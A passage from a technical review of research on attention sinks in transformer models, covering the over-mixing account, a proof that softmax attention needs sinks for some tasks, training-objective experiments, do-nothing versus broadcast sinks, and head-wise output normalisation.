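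Results from language models suggest the same. Qiu and colleagues' gated and ungated models retrieved about equally well at the lengths used in training, and Gollapudi and colleagues' sink logit barely improved recall.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues give the fullest argument that sinks are useful. Every attention layer mixes content between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations could become too similar to tell apart. They call this over-mixing. To measure it, they ask how much a small change to token $i$'s input changes token $j$'s representation after $L$ layers, and they prove an upper limit:

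$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}\, \bar a^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar a$ is the total attention, over all heads, at one step of a path from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. Attention to the first token doesn't count towards paths between later tokens. If a sink halves the attention at three steps of a path, that path contributes an eighth as much. This lowers the limit on mixing, although the actual mixing could be well below the limit with or without the sink.

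To test the idea, they changed one word in an input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when the input had no start marker. But removing the marker may disrupt a model in other ways. They also trained their own models of 120 million parameters with the marker always in first place. Removing it from those models' inputs cut the share of sink heads from 91 per cent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the wider spread could be a symptom of general breakdown.

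The same small models provide better evidence on whether strong sinks matter. Barbero and colleagues varied how they packed documents into training sequences and where they put the start marker. Excluding runs in which they removed a marker the model relied on, the share of sink heads ranged from 28 to 91 per cent, but the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70, so having three times as many sink heads made almost no difference to prediction.

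The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer inputs. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with more than 80 per cent of their attention on the first token rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 405 billion. This matches the prediction about model size, but another possible explanation is that larger models have more specialised heads that are idle most of the time.

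The evidence on whether training on longer inputs produces more sinks is mixed. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token inputs and many in those trained on longer ones. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, however, the share of sink heads was 42 per cent when the training length was 256 tokens and 46 per cent when it was 4,096.

### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

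If sinks serve a useful function, training should produce them through whatever mechanisms a model has. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to three parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first layer's processing of the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrices. Setting the constant to zero cut attention on the first token from 56 to 25 per cent. Giving the first token the second token's position encoding cut it to 2 per cent. Other models lack one or another of these parts but still form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can build a sink in several ways, so blocking one may not be enough to prevent it, but they leave open whether the sink helps or harms.

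*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, March 2026) proves that a softmax model has to form a sink for some tasks. The proof uses a task in which each input begins with a fixed start token, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. Barbero and colleagues' apostrophe head in Gemma behaves similarly.

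Suppose the tokens so far, apart from the start token, have values of 2, 6 and 4. The head should output 4 if the current token is the trigger and 0 otherwise. But any weighted average of 2, 6 and 4 is at least 2. To output less than 0.02, the head must give these tokens together less than 1 per cent of its weight and put the rest on the start token, whose value can be zero.

With values of both signs, a head could also reach zero by cancellation, but the same weights would not cancel for every text. The other way out is to shrink the ordinary tokens' value vectors, and the proof shows why this fails:

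1. Suppose the head gives some ordinary tokens a noticeable weight at positions where it must output zero. Their value vectors must then be close to zero.
2. Because the content is random, two of these tokens must differ clearly in some coordinate.
3. Place each of them between the start token and a trigger. The correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens.
4. The model's outputs are nearly the same, because both value vectors are close to zero. Its error therefore can't be small.

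For a model with one softmax layer, Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error approaches zero, the attention weight on the start token approaches one at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the result is only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions.

ReLU attention solves the same task without a sink. Ran-Milo's version sets each weight to $\max(0, x_{t,s})/(t-1)$. When the current token is the trigger, the model can learn to give every token except the start token a score of 1. All other scores can be 0. Each non-start token then gets a weight of $1/(t-1)$ at the trigger, which gives the exact average, and all other weights are zero. As predicted, when Ran-Milo trained models on 16-token inputs, the softmax models formed strong sinks and the ReLU models formed none. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head had no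 sink although others did.

The proof that sinks are necessary applies only to attention rules whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and in which an extra token never raises another token's weight. A sink logit lets the total fall towards zero, and an output gate can shrink the output after the weights are set, so the theorem covers neither. It also assumes a model made only of attention layers and a task in which only the start token has no content. It doesn't imply that a language model needs to put nearly half its attention on the first token.

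The theorem also suggests that a large sink doesn't have to hurt a model's use of context. A softmax model can solve this task with arbitrarily small error, averaging everything in the text when it reaches the trigger, while putting nearly all its attention on the start token at every other position.

### Weakening the sink without changing the architecture

A cleaner test would change the sink and keep the architecture. In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues came close by changing only the training objective. Their models have eight softmax layers and about a million parameters. Each 96-token input contains four key-value pairs among filler, and the model must return the value for a given key. One group of models learned only from the final answer, while the other also learned to predict the next token at every position.

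| The loss covers | Sink mass in each of three runs | Average sink mass | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer and every next token | 0.455, 0.089, 0.405 | 0.316 | 32.0% |
| The answer only | 0.051, 0.046, 0.050 | 0.049 | 33.3% |

The models trained with a loss only on the answer have practically no sink. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens so far would have a sink mass of 0.044 at this length, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. The lack of a sink fits the abstention account, since a head needs a way to do nothing mainly at positions where its output affects the loss.

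Recall was about the same with and without the sink, but poor in both groups. A model that picked one of the four values at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, so real retrieval accounts for only 7 or 8 points. With 384 test inputs per group, the difference in recall has a standard error of about 3.4 points, before counting variation between training runs. If the sink halved the model's real retrieval, the effect would be hard to detect.

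The objective could also affect recall directly. The filler partly repeats, so predicting it teaches the model to look up information from earlier in the text, and this practice might offset any harm from the sink.

The baseline's sink mass varied fivefold between runs that differed only in random seed, which makes other comparisons at this size unreliable. For instance, Rizwan and colleagues found a sink mass of 0.095 when 15 per cent of the filler was random and 0.438 when half was. The abstention account predicts this increase, but each figure comes from a single run, and both lie within the range of the three baseline runs.

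Their test of an output gate was inconclusive for the same reason. Average sink mass was 0.261 with the gate and 0.316 without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The gate also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' models. It therefore rarely suppressed a head's output, and the test provides little evidence about gates that do close. Training was very short, at about 2.3 million tokens, compared with 400 billion for Qiu and colleagues.

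Rizwan and colleagues also conclude that a preference for certain positions in the text doesn't follow the sink. But their summaries of the gated model's recall on 768-token inputs conflict. One shows recall rising from about 22 per cent at the start of the input to 50 per cent at the end, while another shows 36 per cent in both the first and last quarters.

Sun and colleagues ran similar experiments at a larger scale, with 7-billion-parameter models. They kept ordinary softmax attention and changed only which positions in each text counted towards the training loss.

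| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Share of sink heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The last model has about an eighth as many sink heads as the first and predicts text equally well. The model with the fewest sinks does somewhat worse, but its loss covers only half as many positions per text. A large softmax model evidently doesn't need most of its sinks, and losing them doesn't noticeably improve its predictions.

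These results fit poorly with the over-mixing account, under which models trained only to predict late positions in long texts should have stronger sinks. Running needle tests on these models would separate the effect of the sink from that of the architecture better than any comparison between attention designs. The test would still be imperfect, because training only on late positions also gives a model more practice with long inputs.

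### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink that the debate so far has treated as the same, and that look identical in a map of attention weights. A do-nothing sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

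They show that a head can't do nothing through a sink with a long value vector. If the head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on the sink and its output has length at most $\delta$, then

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon\, V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. A head with 98 per cent of its weight on the sink can output exactly zero only if the sink's value vector is at most about 2 per cent as long as the longest one.

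Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. In the largest version, do-nothing sinks appeared mostly in early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks appeared in deeper layers. The do-nothing sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length.

They then intervened on each kind of sink. Zeroing a do-nothing sink's value vector barely changed the model's final representations. Blocking attention to the sink changed them much more, because that attention then went to tokens with real content. With broadcast sinks, both interventions had a large effect. Swapping in the same sink's value vector from another image had a much smaller effect, so these sinks seem to supply mostly a constant and little information about the particular image.

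The effect of removing a sink can therefore depend on its type. A do-nothing sink is safe to remove if the head gets another way to do nothing, but removing a broadcast sink takes away something later layers use, unless the model has another source for it.

Fesser and colleagues also trained image models with an output gate, with a separate pathway that adds a shared vector to every token, or with both. When a model had the pathway, they penalised attention outputs that were the same for all tokens. They tested each model's features on classifying images (ImageNet) and on labelling regions within them (VOC).

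| Model | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | VOC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Output gate | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Shared pathway and penalty | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Gate, shared pathway and penalty | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

The number of sinks is a poor guide to how good a model is. The gate reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. The model with the fewest broadcast sinks had the worst features, although the penalty itself may have harmed them.

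All of this evidence comes from toy tasks and image models, in which every token can attend to every other. In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so a sink there can't gather information from the rest of the text, though it could still broadcast a constant. Fu, Zeng and colleagues' deletion test suggests that language models have both kinds of sink, since removing the first token's value did harm only when the removal included heads with weaker sinks.

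Su and colleagues' definition would exclude a broadcast sink that supplies something useful. Sink mass includes both this kind of sink and the kind that fits the definition, so a model whose sink mass falls could have lost either.

### Normalising each head's output

The rescaling that Li and colleagues published in May 2026 weakens the sink without giving heads a new way to abstain. It changes each head's output $o_t$ to

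$$\hat o_t = \frac{o_t}{\text{RMS}(o_t)} \odot \gamma$$

RMS is the root mean square of the output's coordinates, and $\gamma$ is a learned vector that all heads share, so it can't scale down one head alone.

The rescaling stops the first token's output from standing out, and it also makes the heads' outputs more similar in size. Normally, a head that concentrates on a few tokens produces a larger output than one that averages over many, and that larger output gives it more influence.

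Li and colleagues trace the sink to the first token's unusually variable attention output. To check that variability matters and not just size, they altered the eleventh token's attention output in Llama-2-7B. The token became a sink when they exaggerated the output's difference from the average, but not when they multiplied the whole vector by the same factor. This helps explain why the sink forms at the first token, but not what attention heads use it for.

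Head-wise normalisation also sped up training in the small models. Validation loss fell from 2.781 to 2.742, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the standard deviation between the four random seeds was only about 0.01.

The effective rank of the hidden states, a measure of how many independent directions they use, also rose from 344 to 446. If the sink were the main protection against over-mixing, weakening it should have made the tokens more alike. But massive activations can lower the effective rank, so part of the rise may come from shrinking them rather than from less mixing.

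The lower loss doesn't show that the sink caused the baseline's higher loss. Normalisation changes the size of every head's output and gradients, and Qiu and colleagues got about half of their output gate's perplexity improvement with the sink almost intact. Li and colleagues didn't test retrieval, faithfulness to a text or order sensitivity, and they name billion-parameter models as the next step.
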